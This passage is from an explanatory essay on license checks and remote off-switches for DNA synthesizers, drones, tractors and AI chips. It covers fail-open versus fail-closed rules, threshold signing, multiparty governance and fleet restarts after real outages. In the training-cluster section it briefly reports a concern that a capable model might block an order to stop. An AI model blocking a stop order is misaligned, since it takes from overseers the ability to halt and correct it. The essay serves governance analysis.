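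If the task is too long to finish, the device can make a safe stop by moving to a state in which switching off does no damage. A drone lands, a chemical plant closes its valves in the right order, and a computer saves its work. The device must reserve enough permission for this procedure, so that the license check cannot, for example, halt a drone's motors during landing. If a device can stop safely within minutes, C may be only the lost time, which makes failing closed much easier to justify.

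Local override lets people at the device decide whether it keeps running, since they may know that a storm has cut the line or that a patient is waiting. The device records who used the override, when and why, signs the record so that nobody can alter it later, and sends it once contact returns. The authority can then question the user. This deters a hospital manager, who can be traced and could lose their job, but not a thief, who will never let the device reconnect.

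An override therefore has to be limited as well as recorded. One sensible model is the Department of Defense's two-person rule, which requires at least two qualified people whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. The device could require two staff members to present separate keys, run for 12 hours per use, and refuse a third use until the authority had reviewed the first two. A gang with both keys could still run the device for 24 hours, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the device can do in that time.

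### Five devices

The figures below are illustrative. The harm figures are especially uncertain, and they are averages over many kinds of misuse, most of which would be far less serious than the worst.

| Device | C, per hour | H, per hour | Stop if q exceeds | What to do in silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesizer | $50 | $5 million | 0.001% | Refuse new sequences; repeat approved ones |
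| Drone in flight | $100 for landing early | $10,000 | 1% | Land safely, then stay grounded |
| Tractor at harvest | $1,000 | $100 | 91% | Keep working |
| Cluster training a frontier model | $80,000 | $8 million | 1% | Run for a few days, save, then stop |
| Chips serving a hospital | $100,000 | $1,000 | 99% | Keep approved programs running |

A laboratory can usually wait a day for a piece of DNA, but misuse of a synthesizer could contribute to an epidemic. With these figures, the synthesizer should stop if more than one in 100,000 machines that lose contact with the authority is misused. Letting it finish its current task would be a poor compromise, because that task may be the harmful one. It would be better to let the laboratory repeat sequences that the authority had already approved for it, using a signed list stored in the machine.

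How well a revocation check that fails open works also depends on who the misuser is. An outsider who sends an honest laboratory an order signed with a stolen key probably can't block the laboratory's connection, so the check would still catch many such orders, as it does for programs sent by email. The check is worthless if the misuser is the laboratory's owner, who can block the connection.

Drones routinely lose their signal, for example behind a hill. Cutting a drone's motors over a missing license would make it fall, so the table uses the consequences of an early landing instead. Many drones already return to their starting point or land when they lose their radio link. The permission check is most useful before takeoff, when refusal does little harm, and India's scheme checked permission then. A drone with permission for a set time and area can complete its flight without further contact,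 even if someone is jamming it, and then stay grounded until it receives new permission.

This would not stop a drone that received permission and then attacked someone. A landing order might arrive too late, since an attack can take only minutes. Making every drone land as soon as it lost contact would do little to prevent such attacks, but it would let anyone with a jammer bring down ambulance and police drones.

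Under this rule, a tractor should clearly fail open at harvest. A few lost days can spoil a crop, rural mobile coverage is often poor, and a misused tractor does limited harm. A country's enemy could do much more damage by halting its harvesters than thieves do by stealing some. The owner can still ask for a stop order after a theft, although a thief can escape it by removing the antenna. A manufacturer that wants a stricter check could require one at the start of the season, when the farmer has weeks to get a faulty connection repaired. The rule would also favor failing open for most other equipment whose misuse does less harm than a shutdown.

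The operators of a cluster training a frontier model would lose money by stopping, but little else, because training programs regularly save their progress and the run could resume later from the last saved copy. At $80,000 an hour, a ten-day stoppage would cost $19.2 million. Most of the harm from a forbidden training run would come after it finished, when someone used the model. A three-day grace period would let a misuser complete about 3 percent of a three-month run. The danger is therefore below the average of $8 million an hour in the first days of the authority's silence, and above it in the last days before the run finishes.

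This makes a grace period followed by a safe stop the best choice for the cluster. Finishing the current task would be the worst choice, because the task is the whole run. The authority also knows where a licensed cluster is and can send someone to find out why it went silent. The grace period should be much shorter if the chips are already running a capable model. Ma and Forzani worried that a model might block an order to stop, and a model able to do that might do serious harm within hours.

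Chips serving a hospital should keep running their approved programs when the authority is silent, with an override for installing an urgent repair. This is nearly the opposite of what the rule requires for the training cluster, even though the chips may be physically identical. Doctors may depend on the hospital's chips to read scans or watch patients for signs of deterioration. If the chips shut down whenever they lost contact with the authority, criminals could stop them by cutting a cable and extort money from the hospital.

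The main risk is that a smuggler would pass off training chips as hospital chips. Because an owner could lie about a chip's purpose, the authority would have to write the purpose into the signed license while contact was still working, after confirming that the hospital existed and needed that many chips. The license could also limit how many chips may work together. Stolen hospital chips could then run only a few approved medical programs, though indefinitely, which is why the table puts H at only $1,000. If they could instead join a training cluster, H would be far higher and failing open would no longer be justified.

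### The most dangerous uses

The argument for failing closed on the most dangerous uses is that a shutdown causes a delay, while misuse could cause an epidemic that nobody can undo. If a synthesizer stops for a week, its users lose a week, and they can reduce the loss with longer licenses, backup routes for renewal and stocks of important materials. Failing open would also waste much of the effort spent on proofs, secure processors and licensing, because a misuser could defeat them all by unplugging the network cable.

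The argument against it is that a society may need the dangerous machines in the same emergency in which the authority is silent. During an epidemic, laboratories use DNA synthesizers to develop tests and vaccines. An attacker who released a virus would have good reason to attack the licensing authority on the same day. The real C would then be far more than $50 an hour, and it would be highest when the authority was most likely to be silent. A list of approved sequences would not help much, since the virus might be new. The same problem could arise with AI chips if defenders needed them to find and repair software flaws during a large cyberattack.

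Very large estimates of H cause another problem. If the designer assumes that an hour of misuse could cost trillions of dollars, almost any q justifies a stop, and the rule no longer distinguishes a careful policy from a reckless one. An authority could use the same reasoning to require even equipment that poses little danger to fail closed. The estimate should therefore include how likely the misuse is to succeed and how much of it a stop would prevent. If a misuser could easily obtain an uncertified synthesizer, stopping the certified ones would prevent much less harm than the figure in the table.

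For new DNA sequences and very large training runs, the case for failing closed still seems stronger, provided that the license lasts through ordinary outages. Someone misusing these devices often controls the connection and could cut it, so failing open would offer almost no protection. But the emergency objection is serious enough that the devices need a second way to get permission, from people who can act when the main authority is down. Laboratories could name these people in advance and rehearse with them, much as Britain, in a more extreme case, gives its submarine commanders instructions before they sail. Without such a backup, operators would have a good reason to want a way around the lock.

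## Limiting the authority's power to disable

If a laboratory can get permission from someone else when the main authority is down, the main authority can no longer stop the laboratory's machines on its own. Several limits on an authority's power divide the decision to disable a device among more people. Others leave the decision with the authority but make it slower, more public or more expensive to abuse. Many of these limits also make it harder to stop a dangerous device quickly.

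### Splitting the signature

Threshold signing makes a message valid only when at least k of n key holders have signed it. The idea goes back to *How to Share a Secret*, a 1979 paper by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, which showed how to divide a secret number so that any k people can recover it together. To let any two of five people recover the secret, its owner draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each person a different point on the line. Any two people can redraw the line and read off the secret, but one person can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. For a threshold of three, a parabola replaces the line.

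If the secret is a signing key, recovering it puts the whole key in one place, where someone could copy it. Threshold signature schemes avoid this by having each holder sign with a share of the key. Software then combines the results into one signature. According to *FedPoP* (2025), which uses such a scheme in machine learning, anyone can verify the combined signature without learning who took part. That may protect signers from pressure, but it also hides who approved a bad license.

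Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for a more open method. The device stores a list of signers and their public keys, checks each signature separately, ignores duplicates, and accepts the message once it has counted k valid ones. Everyone can then see who signed. Proving that a particular signer didn't sign is much harder, and they think it would probably require evidence from every piece of hardware that holds that signer's private key.

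### How many can approve and how many can block

When a license needs k of n signatures, any k signers can approve anything, and any n − k + 1 can stop the fleet by refusing, because only k − 1 signers remain. The table assumes five signers with independent outages, each reachable 99 percent of the time.

| Signatures needed | Signers who can block | Chance that enough are reachable | Time per year without enough |
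|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 99.99999999% | A few thousandths of a second |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 99.999995% | 1.6 seconds |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 99.999% | 5 minutes |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 99.9% | 8.6 hours |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 95.1% | 18 days |

If licensing requires three of five signers, it fails only when at least three are unreachable. There are ten possible trios, and the chance that a given trio is unreachable while the other two signers are reachable is 0.01³ × 0.99². Multiplying by ten and adding the chances that four or five are unreachable gives about one in 100,000. If licensing requires all five signers, the chance that it works is 0.99⁵, or 95.1 percent. It would therefore be unavailable for about 18 days a year, compared with less than four days if it relied on a single signer.

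*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) describes the same tradeoff for someone protecting money. If any one of five keys is enough to sign, the owner needs only one to spend the money, but so does a thief. A higher threshold makes theft harder and makes the owner more likely to be locked out after losing a key. An authority also faces the risk that its signers will refuse to sign.

Longer licenses help when signers are unreachable by accident, but not when a signer refuses. If a license has three days left, the signers don't all have to be reachable at once, as long as enough of them sign within three days. Even requiring all five of five signers might then work well in ordinary outages. But a signer can refuse indefinitely, which is longer than any practical license lasts.

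The signers also have to be independent in practice. If all five used the same cloud company and it was down 0.1 percent of the time, the three-of-five scheme would fail for almost nine hours a year instead of five minutes.

### When stopping needs the signatures

If a stop order needs signatures from k of n signers, any k of them can stop the fleet, and any n − k + 1 can keep it running by refusing to sign. Refusing has the opposite effect when devices need signed licenses to keep running. Under a five-of-five rule, a single refusal halts a fleet that needs licenses but prevents the shutdown of a fleet that stops only when ordered to.

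If three of five signers must approve a stop order or a license renewal, it takes three signers to stop a fleet, either by signing the order or by refusing to renew. But if three signers lose their connections for a month, only a fleet with licenses shorter than a month stops. A stop order also leaves evidence that somebody decided to stop the devices, whereas a refusal to renew may look like an ordinary delay.

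Because an owner can block a stop order, a designer might combine stop orders with expiring licenses. For example, any one of five signers could renew a device's license for a month, and any four could sign an order to stop the device. The order would promptly stop an honest owner's device, but a smuggler who blocked it could keep using the device for up to a month, or longer if even one signer renewed the license.

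### Which governments have to agree

Petrie and colleagues mention two ways for governments to share control of licenses. A device might accept a license from any one government in a set, or it might need signatures from all or a majority of them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests the first as a protection against abuse. If any of several major states could license a chip, the chip would stop only if all of them refused.

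This would do much to reassure a buyer who fears being cut off by one country, but little to restrain a government that wanted to license its own dangerous project. Requiring every government's signature would prevent that, but it would also let each of them shut off everyone else's chips. A threshold in between would reduce both risks but not eliminate them.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a more centralized scheme. A national regulator or treaty body would set computing quotas and issue licenses, so that governments could halt large AI projects even after the chips were in use. A single body can act faster than several, but a user it treats unfairly cannot get a license elsewhere.

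According to Ansari, nobody has built a prototype of multiparty approval for training runs. Unanswered questions include how to manage the keys, how to choose the signers, and what to do when a signer does not respond in time. The last is especially awkward because an attacker can remove an opponent by cutting its connection if the system drops silent signers and lowers the threshold, but a signer can veto a license without admitting it if the system waits.

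### Who can change the rules

An authority that cannot refuse a license might still write a rule that forbids what a particular user does. FlexHEG devices would accept new rules as firmware updates, so control over updates matters as much as control over licenses. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a fixed range. An update could also change the list of signers or the threshold. Unless these updates need wider agreement than others, a temporary majority could remove the minority from the list.

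Aarne and Petrie's basic plan is approver consensus, in which every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, has to sign each update. Smaller states could share one seat as a bloc. Any approver can veto a rule aimed at it, but the most risk-tolerant approver in effect sets the safety level, and agreement may come too slowly for a fast-moving technology.

The alternative is a vote, but Aarne and Petrie point out that a majority could pass a rule throttling a type of chip or AI model that mainly one state uses, perhaps to force it to share technology. This would be an international version of withdrawing a whole drone model to ground one group. They therefore expect major states to insist on a veto, although some might accept majority rule as a check on any state that becomes too powerful.

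#### Updates that expire

Each flexHEG update would expire after a set time, perhaps only a month while the firmware was new and likely to need fixes. If every approver also had to sign each update, this would be a serious threat to availability, because one approver could stop every device by refusing to sign the next update. It could demand concessions in return for its signature. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which an approver has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. By refusing to sign, it could disable everyone else's chips and keep using its own.

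One proposed remedy is to require fewer approvals to extend the current update than to pass a new one. Suppose there are three approvers. If any one can grant an extension, all three have to refuse before the fleet stops. If an extension needs two approvals, two approvers can stop the fleet and make demands of the third. If it needs all three, any one approver can stop the fleet, as it could without the remedy.

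Easy extensions allow a different kind of cheating. After all three approvers agree on stricter rules, one might secretly extend the old rules and use them in some of its data centers, where the chips could not tell that a newer update existed. Chips could prove which version they were running, but a government could claim that some had been lost in transit and run them in a hidden data center. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's key in a secure processor that numbers everything it signs and won't produce two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

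They also consider accepting the veto, on the grounds that AI development could affect everyone and should need the consent of all the major parties. This would be much easier to defend if the veto covered only chips used for research, not those running hospitals and other services.

#### Rights that nobody can revoke

A baseline ruleset is a fixed set of permissions that stays in force after a license or update expires. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. It might allow any computation on a cluster too small to be dangerous, and any program the authorities had once approved as permanently safe. Someone who controlled the licenses could then restrict a user's work but could not stop it entirely. Petrie and colleagues note that if most popular AI models were on the approved list, most chips that only run models might need no license.

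The baseline would also make deadlock among the approvers less damaging, possibly enough to make extensions unnecessary. But it would permanently limit what a justified emergency stop could do. Nobody could withdraw permission for a listed model that turned out to be dangerous, or force owners to fix a flaw in the baseline. Petrie and Aarne see no simple way to set the level, because a generous baseline would leave little to govern and a very strict one would protect almost nobody.

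A ratchet would go further by letting rules become looser but never stricter. Owners would not have to fear a future update, so updates could be voluntary. But if new evidence showed that some kind of computing was dangerous, the approvers could not restrict it on existing chips. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might suit a scheme that began with very strict rules after a major incident and relaxed them as people learned more.

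### Processors from rival blocs

Two blocs that share control of the signatures may still suspect each other of hiding something in the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors on each device, with each bloc designing and making one to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could use a hidden flaw in its own processor to get a forbidden computation approved. A country outside both blocs could trust the device as long as it believed the blocs would not collude. The extra cost might be tolerable, for example if security hardware rose from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

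Aarne and Petrie say that each processor would block the use of backdoors in the other. That holds for a backdoor that lets something through, but not for one that stops the chip. A bloc could hide a trigger in its processor that made it give a wrong answer, and the mismatch would lock the device. Accidental faults would also lock the device. If each processor independently failed for one hour in 10,000, the device would be down for about two hours in 10,000. Adding a third processor and taking a majority vote would solve much of this, but it would cost more and require a third bloc that the other two trusted not to take sides.

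### Sovereignty guarantees

Aarne and Petrie use "sovereignty guarantee" to mean a state's assurance that its AI development will not threaten other states, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Such a guarantee would not directly prevent an authority from disabling a country's chips.

It could, however, remove one reason for wanting an off-switch. Aarne and Petrie contrast it with guarantees meant to preserve the balance of power. One version of these guarantees would let each bloc disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding licenses. Aarne and Petrie do not expect blocs to do this regularly. The power to do it is meant to give states that were falling behind enough leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. Extracting concessions by threat would then be the reason for building the switch, although it is an abuse when a certifying authority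 does it to a laboratory.

A state that could offer a convincing sovereignty guarantee might persuade its rivals to do without that leverage. But Aarne and Petrie expect such a guarantee to be extremely hard to verify, since verification could mean monitoring a country's entire research system for weapons nobody has thought of yet. States that were behind might also prefer to bargain early, before they lost the power to do so.

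### Limits on a single decision

An authority can also accept limits on how it treats each user, whether it has one signer or many.

| Limit | Abuse it makes harder | Delay to a justified emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys for batches of devices | One office stopping the whole fleet | Until the slowest office acts |
| Licenses issued in advance | Sudden cutoffs, and threats of them | As long as the stored licenses last |
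| Notice before a stop | Surprise stops that leave no time to object | The notice period, unless emergencies are exempt |
| Published reasons | Retaliation disguised as routine delay | Almost none if the reasons can follow the stop |
| Appeal | Retaliation and biased technical requirements | None if the stop comes first; otherwise the length of the appeal |
| Compensation | Stopping thousands of devices to reach a few | None directly, but officials may hesitate |

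Petrie recommends different signing keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief who steals one key can license only part of the fleet. Batch keys limit abuse by the authority only if separate offices hold them. Even then, if one batch contained all the chips sold to a particular country, its separate key would make that country's chips easier to disable. Aarne and Petrie would give each customer a random mix of devices, to keep anyone from buying up a batch with a hidden flaw. If ten offices each held the key to one batch, this mixing would also limit a hostile office to disabling about a tenth of a large owner's chips. But all ten offices would have to act to disable chips stolen from every batch.

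Hiding the user's identity is another way to prevent targeting. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could anonymously check its location with a trusted server, so that the server's operator couldn't choose to ignore one owner's chips. They concede that the operator might refuse to answer anonymous requests.

Licenses issued in advance weaken the threat of disablement in proportion to how long they last. For the data center that stood to lose $120 million over 60 days, a 30-day reserve of licenses would halve the loss, and a 60-day reserve would let the owner replace the equipment before losing any running time. However, a thief who stole the chips and the licenses together could also run the chips for those 60 days.

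**Notice.** A law can require 14 days' notice before a refusal to issue a license takes effect, but a device can't enforce this, because it can detect only that no license has arrived. The owner is protected only by the licenses already in hand, so those have to last at least 14 days. A device could enforce notice of a stop order by showing the order to its owner and waiting two weeks before obeying. In an emergency, it could obey immediately if four of five signers had signed instead of the usual three, and restart after 72 hours unless they renewed the order. This would protect honest owners well, but it would not help against an owner who blocked the order.

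*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes a gentler sequence of responses. A chip that missed a compliance check would lose some capabilities instead of shutting down. An owner who broke the rules would first have to correct the problem under closer monitoring, and could lose certification if the problem continued. Serious or repeated violations would go to a multilateral body. This process is sensible for a data center with late paperwork, but far too slow for a laboratory making a virus.

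Requiring the authority to publish its reasons works only if it must also answer by a deadline, after which silence counts as a refusal that the user can challenge. A public log of signing decisions would let outsiders compare how the authority treated similar applicants. If publishing a reason would warn a suspect, the authority could give it to a reviewer under seal.

**Appeal.** *The Open-Weight Paradox* would give civil society groups access to the logs and the right to challenge decisions before independent review bodies. It would also have the authority's mandate expire unless lawmakers renewed it. But a 60-day appeal is little use to a laboratory with a seven-day license, and a ruling in the laboratory's favor does not restart a machine if the signers ignore it. A review body with its own key could issue short licenses while it heard the case, though a careless or corrupt reviewer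 could use that key to keep a dangerous device running.

Compensation makes broad measures expensive. If the authority owed $200 a day for each grounded drone, grounding all 5,000 drones of one model for a week would cost it $7 million, while grounding only the 20 it wanted to stop would cost $28,000. It could reduce the bill by quickly exempting everyone else, so exempted owners should still be paid for the days they lost before the exemption. The expense might also make officials hesitate to ground a model with a real battery fault. Paying from a separate public fund would make them less hesitant, but it would also remove much of the deterrent against broad measures.

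### Collusion and deadlock

Signers who share an off-switch still have the power, together, to disable devices. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Vipra's warning that governments could use hardware controls to shut down computing they found inconvenient, and that such controls tend to spread beyond their original purpose.

Collusion can make a threshold much weaker than it looks. Suppose each of five signers has a 10 percent chance of going along with an abusive refusal. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three do so is about 0.9 percent. If three of them belong to an alliance that always votes together, it is 10 percent, the same as with a single signer. Adding more members of the alliance would not make users any safer. Choosing rivals as signers makes collusion less likely but deadlock more likely, since rivals may refuse to sign for reasons unrelated to the device.

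Aarne and Petrie accept that a global scheme could be abused. To guard against collusion, they would require consensus for new rules and let any of several states issue a license. To deal with deadlock, they propose extensions and the baseline ruleset. They would also restrict enforcement to specialized AI chips, keep it off personal devices, and have participating states write protections into their laws or constitutions.

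They add that governments are unlikely to build such a system unless they think AI may be as dangerous as nuclear technology, in which case they would impose some oversight anyway. FlexHEG could make that oversight more private, transparent and multilateral. This is a fair reply to someone who assumes the alternative is no control, but it is less convincing as a defense of the off-switch, because inspections and reporting rules do not let a few signers stop thousands of machines by not signing. The switch would also remain in the chips if worse governments replaced the ones that built it.

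Aarne and Petrie themselves describe an agreement that needs no off-switch. Chips would only produce evidence of how their owners had used them, and an owner could refuse to provide it. States would respond to a refusal or a violation with measures such as sanctions or leaving the agreement. Aarne and Petrie think this would probably be more stable than rules enforced by the chips, because if one side cheated, the other could respond immediately instead of being restricted by its own chips. The main drawback is that the signers could not shut down stolen or smuggled chips.

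## Restarting a stopped fleet, and devices whose authority is gone for good

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Getting about 99 percent of its customers' installations back online took ten days, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Most of the downtime in an outage often comes after its cause has been fixed.

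### Too many requests at once

An outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 closely resembled the failure of a license service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a management system holds a lease on each physical server and renews it by checking in every few minutes. At 11:48 p.m. on October 19, the database these checks depended on became unreachable, and leases began to expire. Virtual machines already running continued to run, but a server without a lease could not start new ones.

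Engineers restored the database at 2:25 a.m. The management system then tried to renew the whole fleet's leases, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines to clear their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m., but a backlog of network settings delayed full recovery until 1:50 p.m. Recovery took more than 11 hours, after an original fault that had lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes.

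Google's cloud had similar trouble in June 2025, when the system that checks whether each request is authorized crashed worldwide. According to Google's report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers switched off the faulty function within 40 minutes. But in one large region the restarting checkers overloaded a database they all relied on, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The checkers lacked randomized exponential backoff, in which each program waits a random time before trying again and waits longer after each failure. Google also decided to make the checks fail open, which is sensible for usage quotas but would be dangerous for a DNA synthesizer.

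A sudden restart can also strain the power supply. During Facebook's outage of October 2021, individual data centers used tens of megawatts less than usual. Facebook (2021) said it restored services gradually because a sudden jump in demand could have endangered everything from electrical systems to stored data.

### How long a restart could take

Suppose an outage has left one million AI chips without licenses, and the authority can sign 200 licenses a second (an illustrative rate). If each chip needs one license, signing them all takes about 83 minutes. In Petrie's embedded design, each chip has many security blocks that need their own licenses. With 1,000 blocks per chip, the authority has to sign a billion licenses, which takes about 58 days.

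If licenses lasted only a few days, the service would never finish restarting the fleet. In three days it could sign about 52 million licenses, enough for 52,000 chips. With three-day licenses, it would then have to start renewing the licenses for those chips, and about 95 percent of the fleet would stay off until the authority added capacity.

An authority with this kind of fleet would need a much faster service even on an ordinary day. Petrie assumes two licenses per block per day, which would take about 23,000 signatures a second in normal operation. A service with that capacity could restart the fleet in 12 hours, the time between renewals. One with ten times the capacity would need 72 minutes, but nine-tenths of its capacity would normally be idle. The authority might not be able to rent extra computers for the day, because Petrie recommends keeping the signing key in specialized secure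 hardware, and an authority should not copy it onto rented machines.

With batching, the fleet would need only one signature per chip, so the restart would again take 83 minutes at 200 signatures a second. A chip could hash its 1,000 random numbers in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until it had a single value for the authority to sign. Each block would receive that signature and about ten of the intermediate values, enough to confirm that its own number was included. Each block would still do its own check, but would need extra circuitry for the hashing.

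One signature could also cover 1,000 chips, which would cut the signing time for the whole fleet to five seconds. Deciding which chips should get a license would then take longer than signing, especially if the authority had to identify the chips stolen during the outage.

If a million chips each retried once a minute, the service would receive nearly 17,000 requests a second, 83 times as many as it could sign. Owners might make this worse by rebooting chips that seemed stuck. The blocks would generate new random numbers after a reboot, so any license already on its way would be useless.

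The authority also has to decide whose requests to serve first. If it serves them in order of arrival, a company whose software resends requests rapidly could get ahead of a hospital. A published order of priority would prevent that and make it harder for the authority to punish a critic by serving it last.

### When a stopped device cannot receive its repair

CrowdStrike's software looks for signs of an attack, and the company frequently sends it new patterns to look for. One pattern in the July 2024 update required a 21st piece of information, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing item. Earlier patterns had accepted anything in the 21st position, so neither testing nor several months of use had revealed the mismatch.

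CrowdStrike's faulty update was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. CrowdStrike had a corrected file ready, but many machines kept crashing before they could download it, because the faulty file was on their disks and the software loads early in startup.

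CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages and checks the results of each stage before starting the next. If the first stage had covered 1 percent of the affected machines and lasted two hours, the error would have reached about 85,000 computers.

Microsoft has since added a way to repair some machines that cannot start. After repeated failures, a computer can enter a separate recovery mode and contact Microsoft's recovery service (Help Net Security, *Windows 11 quick machine recovery*). The tool does not return the computer to an earlier state, so it works only if Microsoft has published a fix (Miller, 2025, *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*).

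A licensed chip similarly needs the parts that request licenses and receive updates to keep working when everything else is off. In Petrie's embedded design, a small controller outside the security blocks could do this, as long as it did not rely on any function the blocks had disabled. A chip whose license has merely expired should then restart easily because nothing in it is broken, but a faulty update to the license check itself would be much more like CrowdStrike's.

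### When someone has to visit each device

Microsoft's *KB5042429* (2024) describes the repair for the CrowdStrike fault. A technician plugged a USB stick into the computer, restarted it, pressed a key to open the startup menu and ran the repair program from the stick. If the disk was encrypted, the technician might also have to enter that machine's own recovery key.

United Airlines' technicians repaired more than 26,000 computers and other devices one at a time at 365 airports, CIO Dive reported. United's disruption lasted three days. Delta's chief executive said his airline had to reset 40,000 servers by hand and lost half a billion dollars in five days (Michigan Public, 2024). After rebooting its machines, Delta needed more time to get its systems working together again.

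AI chips would be easier to reach, since most are in large data centers. At eight chips per server and 15 minutes per server, 500 technicians could restart a million chips in about 63 hours of work each. Chips at small or remote sites would take much longer per device, as the stalled Porsches did.

A manufacturer may find it easier to send new devices if they are cheap, but none could quickly replace a million AI chips. Philips gave customers free replacements after a June 2026 update disabled some of its Hue Bridge Pro lighting hubs (Ars Technica, *Firmware update bricks Hue Bridge Pro devices; Philips gives free replacements*, 2026). Dent (2026) reported on December 1, in *Eight Sleep is replacing older smart bed hubs*, that the mattress company was replacing older hubs that had stopped working.

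### When the recovery system has stopped too

Facebook's 2021 outage began during routine maintenance, when a command meant to measure spare network capacity disconnected all of the company's data centers. A bug kept a checking tool from blocking the command. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, were designed to withdraw from the internet if they couldn't reach a data center. That makes sense when one site has a bad connection, but with every data center disconnected, all the servers withdrew at once even though they still worked.

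Many of the tools engineers needed to investigate relied on the same DNS servers. The normal network and its backup were both down, so Facebook had to send people to the data centers. The buildings were hard to get into, and the equipment inside was hard to modify even in person. Facebook concluded in its account that the added security is still worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That is reasonable for a social network, but slower recovery would do more harm if hospitals were waiting for licenses.

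Automatic repairs can also depend on the failed system. During the AWS outage, credentials expired on some machines that run Redshift, a database service. The software tried to replace those machines, but AWS couldn't start new virtual machines, so the databases stayed unavailable. Operators restored the last of them more than 25 hours after the original fault ended. In Google's outage, the status page ran on the infrastructure that had failed, so customers waited about an hour for the first public report.

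For AI chips, this means a license service must not run on chips that need its licenses. If it did and every license lapsed, the service could not start without a new license, and it could not sign one until it started. Signing needs only ordinary processors, so the direct form of this mistake is easy to avoid.

Indirect dependence is more likely. The authority might screen applications for fraud with an AI model that runs on rented, licensed chips. Its engineers might also rely on AI models in the same data centers to diagnose faults. The authority therefore needs a way to vet applicants and repair its servers without AI, and staff who have practiced doing so. Facebook credited its smooth restart partly to "storm" drills, in which it took a service, data center or region offline, although it had never simulated the loss of its whole network. An authority could go further by letting every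 license in a small test fleet lapse, then restarting the fleet with only the tools that would still work in a real outage.

### Losing the signing keys

All these restarts depend on the authority eventually being able to sign licenses again. Petrie notes that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop for good once their current licenses ran out. An enemy who wanted to ruin a country's AI industry might find it easier to attack the few vaults that hold the keys than thousands of buildings.

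In the embedded design, nobody could rescue the chips by creating a new key, because the public key in their circuits is permanent. In a firmware design, the manufacturer could install a new public key with an update, provided it still had the separate key for signing updates.

Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places. Each complete backup makes loss less likely but theft more likely. Suppose each storage site independently has a 5 percent chance of destruction and a 1 percent chance of theft over the life of the chips.

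| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance that a thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5% | 1% |
| Three complete copies | 0.01% | 3% |
| Five shares, any three of which are enough | 0.1% | 0.001% |

Splitting the key, as in threshold signing, protects against theft much better than keeping complete copies, and still makes loss unlikely. Using separate keys for different batches of chips would limit how many chips one loss could disable. But neither measure helps if the organization that holds the keys closes and nobody takes over its work.

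### Products that outlived their servers

Manufacturers of household devices have closed their servers many times, and the results have depended on what the device could do without them.

| Product | Why the service ended | What owners were left with |
|---|---|---|
| Revolv hub, 2016 | Nest bought the company and ended the service | A dead hub and a refund |
| Insteon hub, 2022 | The company shut down abruptly | A restored service under new owners, for a yearly fee |
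| Gigaset smart home, 2024 | Insolvency; the buyer did not want this business | Dead devices |
| Wemo plugs and other products, 2026 | Belkin ended support | Control through Apple's HomeKit, if it was set up |
| Bose SoundTouch speakers, 2026 | Bose ended its cloud service | Local functions and published specifications |

Revolv's $299 hub controlled lights, locks and thermostats. Nest shut down the hub's service on June 19, 2016, less than three years after the hub went on sale. Gigaset closed its servers on March 29, 2024. Voronova (2024) reports in *A Giga-Sunset For Gigaset IoT Devices* that the company's IoT devices had no local mode and that owners had little reason to expect it to publish its code.

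Bose had planned to end SoundTouch support on February 18, 2026, and to disable the app entirely. After complaints, it moved the date to May 6 and promised a final update that would keep the functions that work without its servers, according to *Bose Throws End-Of-Life SoundTouch Owners a Lifeline*. Bose also published technical specifications so independent developers could write their own tools. Belkin's customers could control Wemo products without its servers or app if the products were configured for HomeKit, 9to5Mac reported.

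Owners have sometimes built their own replacement for a manufacturer's online services, as Pebble watch users did after the company closed in 2016 (*The Verge*, quoted in *Bose Opens SoundTouch API*). Volunteers could not do the same for a licensed chip, because even if they learned exactly what a valid license looks like, they could not sign one without the private key.

### A successor authority

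Another organization could take over the keys and keep issuing licenses. A group of Insteon device owners bought the business and restarted its servers, so the devices worked again. CNX Software's *Is your smart home product being shutdown* (2022) reported that hub users would pay $39.95 a year, which gave the new company a regular income to run the servers.

A successor may also impose worse terms. Futurehome said its bankruptcy made its new subscription fee necessary, according to Ars Technica's *Bankrupt Futurehome suddenly makes its smart home hub a subscription service*. Or the successor may buy the valuable parts of a business without taking on its obligations. Consumer Reports' *Should Humane’s Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* argued that Humane, which made a wearable AI device, might avoid compensating its customers because it sold its assets instead of merging with the buyer.

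Selling the signing keys to the highest bidder would be very dangerous, because the buyer could disable the fleet or license stolen chips. The authority should name its successor in advance and give that successor a sealed share of the key, along with up-to-date records of which devices are stolen. If the authority is a treaty body, the treaty should settle who gets the keys if members leave, because rival successors might each claim them.

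### Laws on minimum support

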